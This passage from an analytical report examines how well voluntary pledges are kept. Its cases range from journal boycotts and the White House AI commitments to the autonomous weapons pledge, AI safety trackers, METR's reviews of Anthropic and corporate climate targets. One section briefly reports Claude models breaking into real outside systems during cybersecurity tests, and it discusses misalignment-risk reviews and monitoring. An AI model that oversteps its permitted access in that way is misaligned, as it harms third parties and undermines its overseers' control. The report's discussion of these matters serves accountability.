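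| Public Library of Science, 2001 | Avoiding more than 98% of biomedical journals | No count; founders say that few kept it in full |
| Elsevier, 2012 | Avoiding one publisher's journals | 38% of those who published broke it within four years |

The two publishing boycotts fit the keep condition. Avoiding one publisher left most researchers with other good journals, and a majority of those who published avoided it for up to four years. Avoiding nearly every journal in biomedicine would have damaged many careers, and hardly anyone seems to have tried. The missile-defence pledge probably required the least sacrifice of the three for most of its signers. If the keep condition holds, most of them kept the pledge, but without a count this is a guess.

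Some promises were also easier to keep alone than others. A professor could forgo an SDI grant without asking anyone, but a paper usually has several authors. A signer who refused to send it to a prestigious journal could hold back a student or collaborator who had promised nothing. Breaking the promise might then seem considerate, which lowers the burden on conscience (C) as well as raising the gain (G).

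The Public Library of Science tried to make its boycott pledge easier to keep by giving researchers another place to publish. With nine million dollars from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, it launched *PLoS Biology* in October 2003 as a free journal that could compete with *Cell*. The new journal soon attracted strong papers, but it published fewer than twenty articles a month, far too few for the nearly 34,000 people who had signed the letter.

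## How precisely the promised act is described

Heyman and colleagues could count breaches of the Elsevier boycott because its main promise was not to publish in Elsevier journals, and publications leave a public record. They could not have counted breaches of a vaguer promise, such as one to "support fair publishing."

A precise promise specifies five things: who acts, what they will or won't do, when the promise starts and ends, what counts as a breach, and who decides if people disagree. It's clear who is bound when an individual signs, but a company's promise may or may not cover its parent and subsidiaries. If there is no end date, a signatory who stops after twenty years has broken the promise. The promise needs to define a breach because a signatory can be only partly involved, like the chemist who is one of many authors on an Elsevier paper. If the text names nobody to settle disputes,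 signatories judge themselves and have a reason to be lenient.

Precision makes a breach easier to detect, but it doesn't make the promise easier to keep. The Public Library of Science letter gave a start date, listed the forbidden acts and specified how soon after publication a journal had to let free archives distribute its papers. It was more exact than the Elsevier pledge, but according to its founders, hardly anyone kept it in full.

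### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists developed a scheme for comparing international agreements, including "soft law", which falls short of fully binding law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates each agreement on three scales. Obligation is how far the agreement legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority it gives to third parties, such as courts, to interpret the rules and settle disputes. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The first three rows of the table follow the paper's ratings, and the others apply the scheme to pledges.

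| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | High | High | Low |
| European competition rules, 1957 | High | Low | High |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Elsevier boycott, 2012 | Low | High | None |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Low | Moderate | None |
| White House AI commitments, 2023 | Low | Low | None |

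Voluntary commitments are low on obligation by definition, so they differ mainly in precision and delegation. An imprecise text can still work if it has enough delegation. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", from standards, such as "do not drive recklessly". A rule defines unacceptable conduct in advance, while a standard leaves that judgment to someone who examines the facts afterwards, usually a court. For example, the US Sherman Act bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a vague phrase that courts have made more precise case by case.

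International bodies with that kind of authority are rare. As Abbott and colleagues point out, the states that a vague norm is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Most researchers' pledges likewise leave interpretation to the researchers who signed them.

### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to mark AI-made audio and images, report on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The three-page text did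 not specify how much of each would be enough.

Wang and colleagues had to make the promises precise before they could score the companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and wrote criteria for scoring each indicator yes or no. To score a yes on "empowering trust and safety teams", for instance, a company had to identify such a team and publish documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

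Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring by coin flip would agree on about 50%. The researchers say the commitments' ambiguous wording was a main reason the scorers disagreed.

A company earned a point only if the team found adequate evidence published by the company itself. A zero could mean that the team found inadequate evidence or none. The team did not use press reports or leaks, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Some companies may therefore have scored zero on commitments they kept, as with model weights, and some points may be undeserved because they rest on companies' own accounts of what they do.

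OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the journal's abstract page gives 52%. The company scores in the paper total 252 of 480 points, or 52.5%. For securing model weights, the paper gives averages of both 17% and 22.9%. The higher figure is impossible because eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, which allows no more than 10 of 48 points, or 21%.

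The seventh commitment had the vaguest wording, with companies "commit[ting] generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, among other aims. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers question whether commitments this general are meaningful. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend fitting promises to each company's business, because some signatories that promised to protect model weights largely don't develop models.

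Vague wording can also lead to opposite verdicts on similar conduct. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the reward schemes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that even a scheme with many such exclusions "arguably complies". But Wang and colleagues did not give Salesforce a point because its scheme did not specify that it covered AI systems.

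Even the range of models covered was unclear. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than "any currently released models, including GPT-4". If "currently" meant July 2023, the promise would soon cover many ordinary models as the technology improved. If it meant the day of each new release, a company slightly behind the leader might never have a model that counted. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so the promise could apply to companies behind the leader too.

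The study can't show that precise promises are better kept. All the companies signed essentially the same commitments, so differences in wording can't explain why OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Comparing one commitment with another is not much better, because they also differ in cost, relevance to each company, and how much a company gains from publicising its actions. The red-teaming commitment listed the risks to test for, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered them all, while every company met the looser promise to report what its models can do. A fairer test would give similar companies differently worded versions of the same promise and check their conduct directly.

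### The pledge against autonomous weapons

The 2018 pledge is more specific. Its signatories promise not to participate in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. But it defines the weapons only in passing, as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". It also presents the promise as a response to the lack of strong international laws and norms, without saying whether the promise would end if governments adopted them. It has no end date or reporting requirement, and it names no one to judge whether signatories have kept their promise. The signature form on the Future of Life Institute's website uses the words "to express your support", which sound more like endorsing a cause than making a promise.

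Some acts would clearly break the pledge. An engineer who writes targeting software for a drone that will choose and kill people on its own has participated in developing such a weapon, and a company that sells the drone has traded in one. Several other cases are open:

- A soldier has a few seconds to approve each target that an AI system proposes. A human has intervened, but may not have exercised much judgment.
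- A company sells a general-purpose AI model to an army, which may or may not build it into a weapon.
- A researcher publishes a method for recognising objects from the air, and a weapons company adopts it.
- A signatory's parent company, which did not sign, takes on the work.

The sale of general-purpose models soon became a practical problem. In July 2025, Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI would help the US Department of Defense apply AI to national security missions. In April 2026, Google, which had by then withdrawn its principle against weapons work, signed a classified contract with the department. According to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), the contract allows the government to use Gemini models for any lawful purpose, with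 no restrictions on autonomous weapons.

The pledge's signers included Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes resigning over the contract and asks how anyone who signed the pledge could stay. In Turner's view, the signers' only honest options were to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit.

Whether any of them broke the pledge depends mostly on what "support" means. If supplying a model without forbidding its use in such weapons counts as support, the contract is hard to reconcile with the pledge. If support means knowingly helping with an actual weapon, there seems to be no public evidence of a breach, and such evidence is unlikely to emerge because the contract is classified. Dean left Google later in 2026 to found a start-up. Turner thinks this honoured the pledge but acknowledges that no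 public information connects the departure with the contract.

Many DeepMind employees wanted a broader promise than the one their company had made. In May 2024, about 200 of them, roughly 5% of the staff, urged it to drop its military contracts, Nover reported for GZERO that year. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The pledge covers only one kind of weapon, so a company could keep it and still lose staff who object to other military work.

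Elon Musk, who signed as an individual, has come closer to what the pledge forbids. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that his companies SpaceX and xAI had entered a contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* gives the prize as $100 million. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the contest's later phases include finding and ultimately attacking targets. Musk could argue that an officer who orders an attack by voice has intervened, so the drones fall outside the definition. A critic could answer that drones that then decide whom to hit are selecting the targets, and the pledge gives nobody the authority to settle the matter.

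Advice is another unclear case. *Elon Musk joins Pentagon project to study the future of warfare* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reported in October that Musk was joining a study for the US military. According to *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), the order setting up the study stresses AI, autonomy and robotics, among other technologies. Someone who helps plan for wars fought with autonomous weapons might be said to support their development, even without working on one.

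### The case for broader wording

A more exact promise can restrain people less. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below that. A sign telling them to drive slowly brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. Similarly, an exact pledge may demand only what signatories already do, and they can see how far they can go without breaking it. If the weapons pledge required a human to approve every target, a company could design a button that lets someone approve fifty at once.

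Exact terms also become outdated. A promise about models more powerful than GPT-4 covered only the most advanced systems in 2023 but would cover many today. Drafters can describe dangerous abilities instead, but those descriptions are often ambiguous, as were some of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Each added detail may also put off some potential signers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a promise has five details, each acceptable to 80% of the people who would sign a vague version. If their objections are independent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, would sign the precise version. This illustrates why organisers who want many signatures keep the text short. The people who still sign may also be those who would have done what the promise asks anyway.

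Broad promises can adapt to cases that nobody foresaw, but they do so reliably only if someone other than the signatory interprets them. The European competition rules explicitly ban price-fixing and also include a general ban on agreements that distort competition, which the European Court applies. A pledge could similarly combine a short list of definite breaches with a general promise and a panel to interpret it.

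### Making a vague promise checkable

Suppose an AI researcher wants to promise, "I will not contribute to dangerous AI." Almost any AI researcher could sign this, and almost none could be caught breaking it, because signers can decide for themselves what is dangerous and what counts as contributing. A checkable version might read:

> From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, I will not train AI models, or write code for training them, for any company that during this period releases a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without first publishing an independent test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If my employer does this, I will stop that work within 90 days. Each January I will publish my employer's name and my job title. The three people named below will decide any dispute.

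| Added detail | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training models or writing code for it | Colleagues can usually tell whether someone does this work | Managing, funding and selling the same models are allowed |
| More than 10²⁷ operations | "Dangerous" no longer depends on the signer's opinion | Companies may not disclose the figure, and later models may be as capable with less computation |
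| A published test for biological weapons | Anyone can see whether the company published one | A poor test is enough, and other dangers, such as cyberattacks, don't count |
| Three years | Signers know how much they are giving up, and researchers know when to count | The promise may end just when it matters most |
| 90 days to stop | Signers don't break the promise the moment their employer does something they couldn't prevent | They can keep working for three months after a release they consider dangerous |
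| A yearly statement | A missing statement is easy to notice | Some people won't want to publish where they work |
| A panel | Signers no longer judge themselves | Someone must find members whom both signers and critics trust |

An engineer who joins the security team of a company that skipped the test would keep the new promise, because security work isn't training. Under the original promise, the engineer's friends and critics could argue indefinitely about whether the engineer had broken it. A professor who publishes a faster training method that the same company then adopts would also keep the new promise, even though the professor may have contributed more to dangerous AI than any single employee. The researcher could add, "I will not knowingly help such a company in any other way." The panel could then consider the professor's case, but signers would no longer know in advance which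 papers they could publish.

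## Public trackers and registries

A panel like that can settle a dispute only if someone brings the dispute to it. Few voluntary commitments give anyone the job of looking for breaches, so the chance of detection (p) depends on journalists, colleagues and the volunteers who run public trackers. A tracker is a public record of whether other people or companies have kept their promises. A registry is a list that signatories join and report to.

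### How monitoring works, and where it fails

Anyone who monitors a promise has to record it as it was made, decide which observable signs count as evidence, collect that evidence, let the signatory reply, publish a verdict and keep the old versions.

Recording commitments is harder than it sounds because official pages change, and a company can drop a promise by deleting a web page if nobody has saved a dated copy. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made promises at a summit in Seoul. The update log on the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations joined the list in February 2025. AGORA's archive entry of the same title (2024) dates its copy to September 2024, so readers can tell that it predates those additions.

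The signs outsiders can see are often a poor guide to whether a promise is kept. The Seoul companies promised to write policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. Outsiders can check whether a policy exists, but not whether staff follow it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a 2024 forum post, complained that people sorted companies by whether they had a policy and paid almost no attention to its contents or whether the company obeyed it.

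Evidence about whether companies keep their commitments comes mostly from the companies themselves. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even when companies claimed to have red-teamed their models thoroughly, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the tests covered. Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. An outsider could hardly have discovered either lapse. But Anthropic also decided how to fix the problem, and its new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

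A reply from the signatory can correct a mistake or narrow a dispute. Transformer reported that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a test required by the White House commitments. A Meta spokesperson answered that the company had no specific test for this but did assess autonomous hacking ability, a possible precursor. This confirmed the gap but gave a reason to think it was smaller. In October 2026, Amodei responded to nine complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei called four of them ordinary business, agreed that Anthropic could have handled three better, and defended the other two, both about its safety policies, as necessary for flexibility. Trackers miss such replies when a company doesn't answer or the tracker's owner has no time to ask.

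How many companies kept the Seoul commitment depends on whether the test is publishing a safety policy or doing everything they promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025. It found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met all parts of the commitment, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A month later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published policies from twelve companies, ten of them original signatories.

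Old versions matter most when a text changes a lot. Anthropic lists all eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy with their dates, and offers a marked-up comparison for four of the seven revisions. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite from February 2026, has none, though the company published its reasons for the rewrite. Trackers should keep their old verdicts too. If a company publishes an overdue policy in March, the February record should still show it as missing.

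### Who tracks the AI companies

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024. He drew up a list of things AI companies should do for safety and scored each company on them. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". By 2025 it covered seven companies, and the best score for preparing to protect models from the most capable state hackers was 5%. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining the site.

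An organisation, the Future of Life Institute, runs the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and none got higher than a C+. Like AI Lab Watch, the index covers safety practice in general, so a company can get a bad grade without breaking any promise.

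The two Seoul lists stay closer to what companies promised. It is unclear whether anyone still updates them, and their best-known results date from early 2025. The White House study stopped at the end of 2024. Since then companies have rewritten policies and released many new models, so a score from either period is weak evidence of whether they are keeping their promises now.

Trackers are also voluntary, so they can lapse for the same reasons as the commitments they follow. The owner of a tracker has to spend time on it every month, while the public benefits even if the owner gets no credit. A signatory who expects the tracker to close within two years also has less reason to worry that a breach in the third year will be noticed.

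### What an outside reviewer can confirm

METR, a non-profit evaluator, now bases some of its work on companies' non-public material. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read redacted and unredacted drafts and received other non-public material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which it had similar access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

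Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. They could judge whether the reasoning supported the conclusion and whether the public version represented the internal one fairly, but they could not check whether the report described Anthropic's tests and monitoring accurately or left out anything important.

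Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the public report alone would have left readers too reassured. They could tell readers which way the withheld evidence pointed, which is useful even though readers still can't examine it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

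That month Anthropic began giving METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR published the first results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore had to take more on trust than in the earlier review, although the reviewers had seen far more.

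The redactions matter because some of Anthropic's promises depend on internal measurements. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that one threshold in its policy referred to AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and acknowledging that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with private data, METR could not settle whether the threshold had been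 reached, though it could say that the public wording was more definite than the evidence.

Preparing for a review can also uncover things a company has missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found an overlooked set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

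Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because the rules on auditors' independence would probably disqualify METR, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In May 2026, however, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion, and a reviewer anxious to please would probably have been gentler. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR's Chris Painter told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth." Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers,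 but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

### A registry for individual researchers

Nobody seems to run a public registry that tracks promises by individual AI researchers. Organisers of open letters do check signatures. The Future of Life Institute, for example, verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a team member review each name. It also contacts some signers directly or links to a public declaration. These checks confirm that a person signed, but don't track what the person did afterwards.

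Finding out whether AI engineers kept their promises would be much harder than counting papers in Elsevier journals, where each breach was itself a publication. An AI engineer might break a promise by changing private code or starting an unannounced training run. Confidentiality agreements limit what colleagues can say, and a title such as "member of technical staff" could belong to almost anyone at the company. Author lists cover only the work that a company chooses to publish. Even if an engineer kept the checkable promise described earlier by moving to the security team in time, outsiders would see no difference, because the employer and perhaps the job title would be the same.

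A registry would therefore have to rely on signers and sometimes on their colleagues, and it would need several parts:

| Part | How it could work | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The signer confirms through an institutional email address or a short call | A message to a work address may reveal the pledge to the employer |
| Consent | The signer chooses whether to publish a name, an employer or neither | An anonymous signer has little reputation at stake |
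| Evidence | Staff compare the signer's employer, job title and publications with the promise | These rarely reveal what someone works on |
| Reconfirmation | Once a year the signer reports that the promise was kept, broken or never tested | Some people won't answer |
| Withdrawal | The signer can leave openly, and the registry records the date | Someone could withdraw the day before accepting a forbidden job |
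| Protection from retaliation | An organisation independent of employers holds private reports and pays for legal advice | It can't stop a manager from quietly denying a promotion |

A notice period would help prevent last-minute withdrawals. If the promise stayed in force for six months after a signer gave notice, a signer with a tempting offer would have to wait or openly break the promise.

Retaliation is the hardest problem, because an honest report may reveal something about the employer. A signer who writes "I stopped this work in May" implies that the company did something in May that triggered the promise. An Anthropic policy protects employees who report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in early 2026 the company added a way to make informal inquiries. That policy concerns the company's promises, so an employee who refuses an assignment because of a personal promise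 may need separate protection, ideally agreed with the employer before signing.

### What silence means

Giving What We Can has spent years asking individuals whether they are keeping a promise, and its records show how much depends on the people who don't answer. By an early count, 386 members had joined before 2014. Of these, 186 had gone silent and 43 had reported giving less than they promised, which leaves 157 known to have kept the pledge. The same records support very different success rates:

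- 41% if everyone who went silent had stopped giving (157 of 386)
- 79% if the count leaves them out (157 of 200)
- 89% if they had all kept giving (343 of 386).

The first and last figures are the limits, and a registry should publish both. To narrow the range, it could pick some of the silent members at random and try hard to reach them. If it found that one in five had kept the promise (an invented figure), the estimate for the whole group would be about 50%. An ordinary survey may not be enough, because people who ignore requests to report donations may well ignore surveys too. When Giving What We Can later surveyed 250 pledgers about the accuracy of their records, 82 responded.

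Some members who don't report are still keeping the pledge, which doesn't require reporting. In the comments on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, one pledger wrote that they had kept it for ten years while barely reporting. A registry for AI researchers could avoid this ambiguity by making a yearly report part of the promise. A signer who stopped reporting would then have broken that term, whether or not they had kept the rest, and the registry could record that specific breach.

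Repeated reconfirmation also corrects optimistic guesses. In 2015 Giving What We Can assumed that giving would decay by 5% a year, leaving 77% after five years, far above the roughly 30% in Whitfield's later data. The organisation's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers were dropping out faster than it had thought.

The same evaluation found that people who first took a trial pledge, a smaller promise for a limited time, and then moved up to the full 10% stayed much longer than the average pledger. The trial may build a habit, or it may screen out people who would have quit anyway. Either explanation is a reason for a registry to offer a one-year promise before a ten-year one. But a trial would help reluctant signers keep their promises only if it builds a habit, since screening doesn't change anyone's behavior.

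### Objections to registries

A registry that publishes success rates can make easy promises look good. A researcher who promises never to build nuclear weapons and never has the chance gets a perfect record, while one who turns down three job offers to keep a promise and then accepts a fourth is listed as a failure. Researchers who promised nothing don't appear. AI Lab Watch avoided the problem by scoring companies against what they should do, but that works only for readers who agree with its criteria. A registry could instead ask signers each year whether the promise had made them turn anything down, and report the success rate separately for those who said yes. Signers might exaggerate, but the separate rate would still be more informative than one that combines tested and untested promises.

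Yearly checks will also deter some people from signing. Suppose 1,000 researchers would sign a plain letter and 30% would keep their word. If a registry deterred 600 of them and 75% of the remaining 400 kept their word, 300 people would keep the promise in both cases, but with the registry the public would also have a good idea of who they were. These figures are invented, and the real tradeoff could easily be worse. Losing signers does the most harm to a conditional pledge, which needs a large number of them before it takes effect. Some people fear exposure enough that "Pacing the Frontier" accepted anonymous signatures.

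The most serious worry is that a registry could become a blacklist. Recruiters could use it to avoid people who might refuse assignments, and activists could use it to harass people who had changed their minds. Governments might want to use it too, as Hicks's remarks about Pentagon grants suggest. Public signature lists already carry some of this risk, but a registry would also list each person's employer and keep it up to date.

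One reply is to keep the names private and publish only totals, for example 400 signers, of whom 310 confirmed, 25 withdrew and 65 did not answer. This would remove most of the penalty (L), since outsiders could not connect a breach with a person. It would still produce a lapse rate for AI researchers' promises, which nobody has now. Signers could choose to be named if they want public pressure to keep their word, as Schelling's house buyer wanted the bet. Private records also make it easier to let people leave. European data-protection law generally allows people to withdraw consent and have their data erased, so a registry there could not promise to keep every old entry, but it could delete the name and keep the count.

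## What breaking a pledge costs, judged by corporate climate targets

A signatory caught breaking a promise may lose the respect of journalists, rating firms or colleagues, and customers and investors may take their money elsewhere. A court or regulator may make them pay, or they may forfeit money they put up in advance. Their reputation and business suffer only if people still care about the promise, but they can forfeit a deposit long after the public has forgotten the promise.

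Corporate climate targets are a good test of the penalties for breaking a pledge, because thousands of companies have set them and most include a number and a final year.

### Targets that ended in 2020

Lu's count of missed and disappeared emissions targets for 2020 comes from a study with Xiaoyan Jiang and Shawn Kim, published in *Nature Climate Change* in January 2025. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by the same three researchers, describes their method. They took companies that had set a target ending in 2020 and looked for any outcome reported in 2020 or later. They found one for 721 of the 1,041 companies, including the 88 that had missed their target. They found none for the other 320 (31%), and called these targets "disappeared". Some of those companies may have met their targets and then merged or stopped reporting, although a company that succeeds usually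 wants people to know.

Companies that missed their targets rarely drew attention to it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of these 88 companies. In 26 of the reports, the company acknowledged falling short, and only 16 used words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". No company issued a press release about a miss. The news media covered three of the 88 companies, all of which had already admitted the failure in their own reports, and covered none of the disappeared targets. Companies that met their targets also got little coverage, with 14 articles about all 633 of them.

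After companies missed their targets, the researchers found no significant change in share prices, trading volume, the tone of press coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Judging by press coverage, the chance that a miss was discovered was about 3%, so these results are weak evidence that investors and journalists would forgive a failure they knew about.

### Rewards for promising

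Announcing the same targets had brought companies significantly better press and higher environmental ratings. Rewarding companies for making a promise without penalising them for breaking it makes promising attractive to those that don't intend to follow through. As an invented example, suppose a promise brings publicity worth $2 million, keeping it costs $20 million, and a discovered failure costs $15 million. With a 3% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $450,000, so a company that never intends to cut emissions gains $1.55 million on average by promising to.

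If better monitoring raised the chance of discovery above 13%, the empty promise would no longer be profitable. But even if discovery were certain, the company would not spend $20 million to avoid a loss of $15 million. It would promise less, or nothing. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that the present system rewards ambition over action, which is what these incentives would produce.

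Shareholders react differently from the press. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements between 2006 and 2023. Over the five trading days around an announcement, share prices fell by an average of 0.235% relative to what market movements would predict, or about $24 million for a company worth $10 billion. Earlier work found no significant price reaction to the announcement of targets that ended in 2020, but it covered only 90 companies.

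Share prices fell more when the promise was more believable, such as when an outside firm had checked the company's emissions figures. Companies with larger falls also later made larger cuts to their emissions intensity, meaning emissions relative to company size. Investors therefore seem to recognize serious promises and treat them as a cost. A sincere company loses value when it makes the promise, while an insincere one gets good press and usually loses nothing when it misses its target.

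Companies may accept the lower share price because they expect climate regulation later. The researchers found that companies that already had targets lost less value when US regulators moved towards compulsory climate disclosure. Managers may also have their own money at stake. Companies that tied executive pay to environmental or social goals were more likely to announce targets and to cut emissions afterwards. Among companies whose shares had fallen at the announcement, only those with such pay schemes cut emissions significantly. The pay schemes may have caused the cuts, or companies that already meant to cut emissions may have been more willing to adopt them.

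### The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The UN-convened Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning removals would balance any greenhouse gases still emitted. They had 18 months to set their first targets for 2030 and three years to cover all or most of nine sectors, including coal, cement, and oil and gas. An outside body had to validate the targets within four years.

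Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, call the Net-Zero Banking Alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, if not the strictest. The alliance could expel a bank that didn't report its progress, but they found no clear sanction for a bank that reported its progress and missed its targets.

The alliance had trouble enforcing its own rules. In 2022 several large US banks threatened to leave over stricter enforcement, and the alliance then said it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. Rives (2024) reports that two European banks left in early 2023. One of them, Germany's GLS Bank, left in protest against other members' weak efforts, after a report that 72% of members were still financing fossil fuel projects in Africa.

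Most of the large departures came after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates* reported that Goldman Sachs announced its exit on 6 December. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America followed before the end of the year. Morgan Stanley announced its exit on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan Chase on 7 January, according to ESG Dive. Canada's six largest banks left later that month. The timeline in Morningstar DBRS's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) shows Japan's largest banks leaving in March.

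The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak. In April it loosened its rules, so that members no longer had to aim strictly at limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left in July and August. According to UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted it, the alliance paused its activities on 27 August and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance. Jessop (2025) reported in *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* that it closed on 3 October 2025.

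### Why the banks left

Political pressure had made membership a business and legal risk. Texas law restricts state bodies from doing business with companies that boycott the energy industry, and the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had been reviewing whether Wells Fargo was one of them. When the bank left the alliance, Paxton announced that he would end the review and that state bodies could do business with the bank. Other Republican politicians warned that membership could breach antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, particularly if it reduced lending to fossil fuel companies. Washington Examiner's *Goldman Sachs pulls out of global climate coalition* notes that 19 Republican attorneys general had announced an investigation in 2022.

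Escaping these threats added to the gain from leaving (G in the keep condition). The departing banks did not publicly cite politics as their reason. But the investigations had been running for about two years when the election made them more threatening, and all six Wall Street exits came within about two months of the vote. Unnamed people familiar with the banks' thinking also gave political pressure as the motive, according to The Star's *Wall Street's top banks quit key alliance* (2025).

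Each exit probably made the next one easier. Goldman Sachs faced the press coverage alone, but later banks could point to the others that had left. UBS said it was leaving "like a number of our global peers", in a statement quoted in Jezebel's *Big Banks Don't See Upside in Climate Promises Anymore*. Each departure also meant that fewer banks were still holding back, so the remaining members had less to protect by staying.

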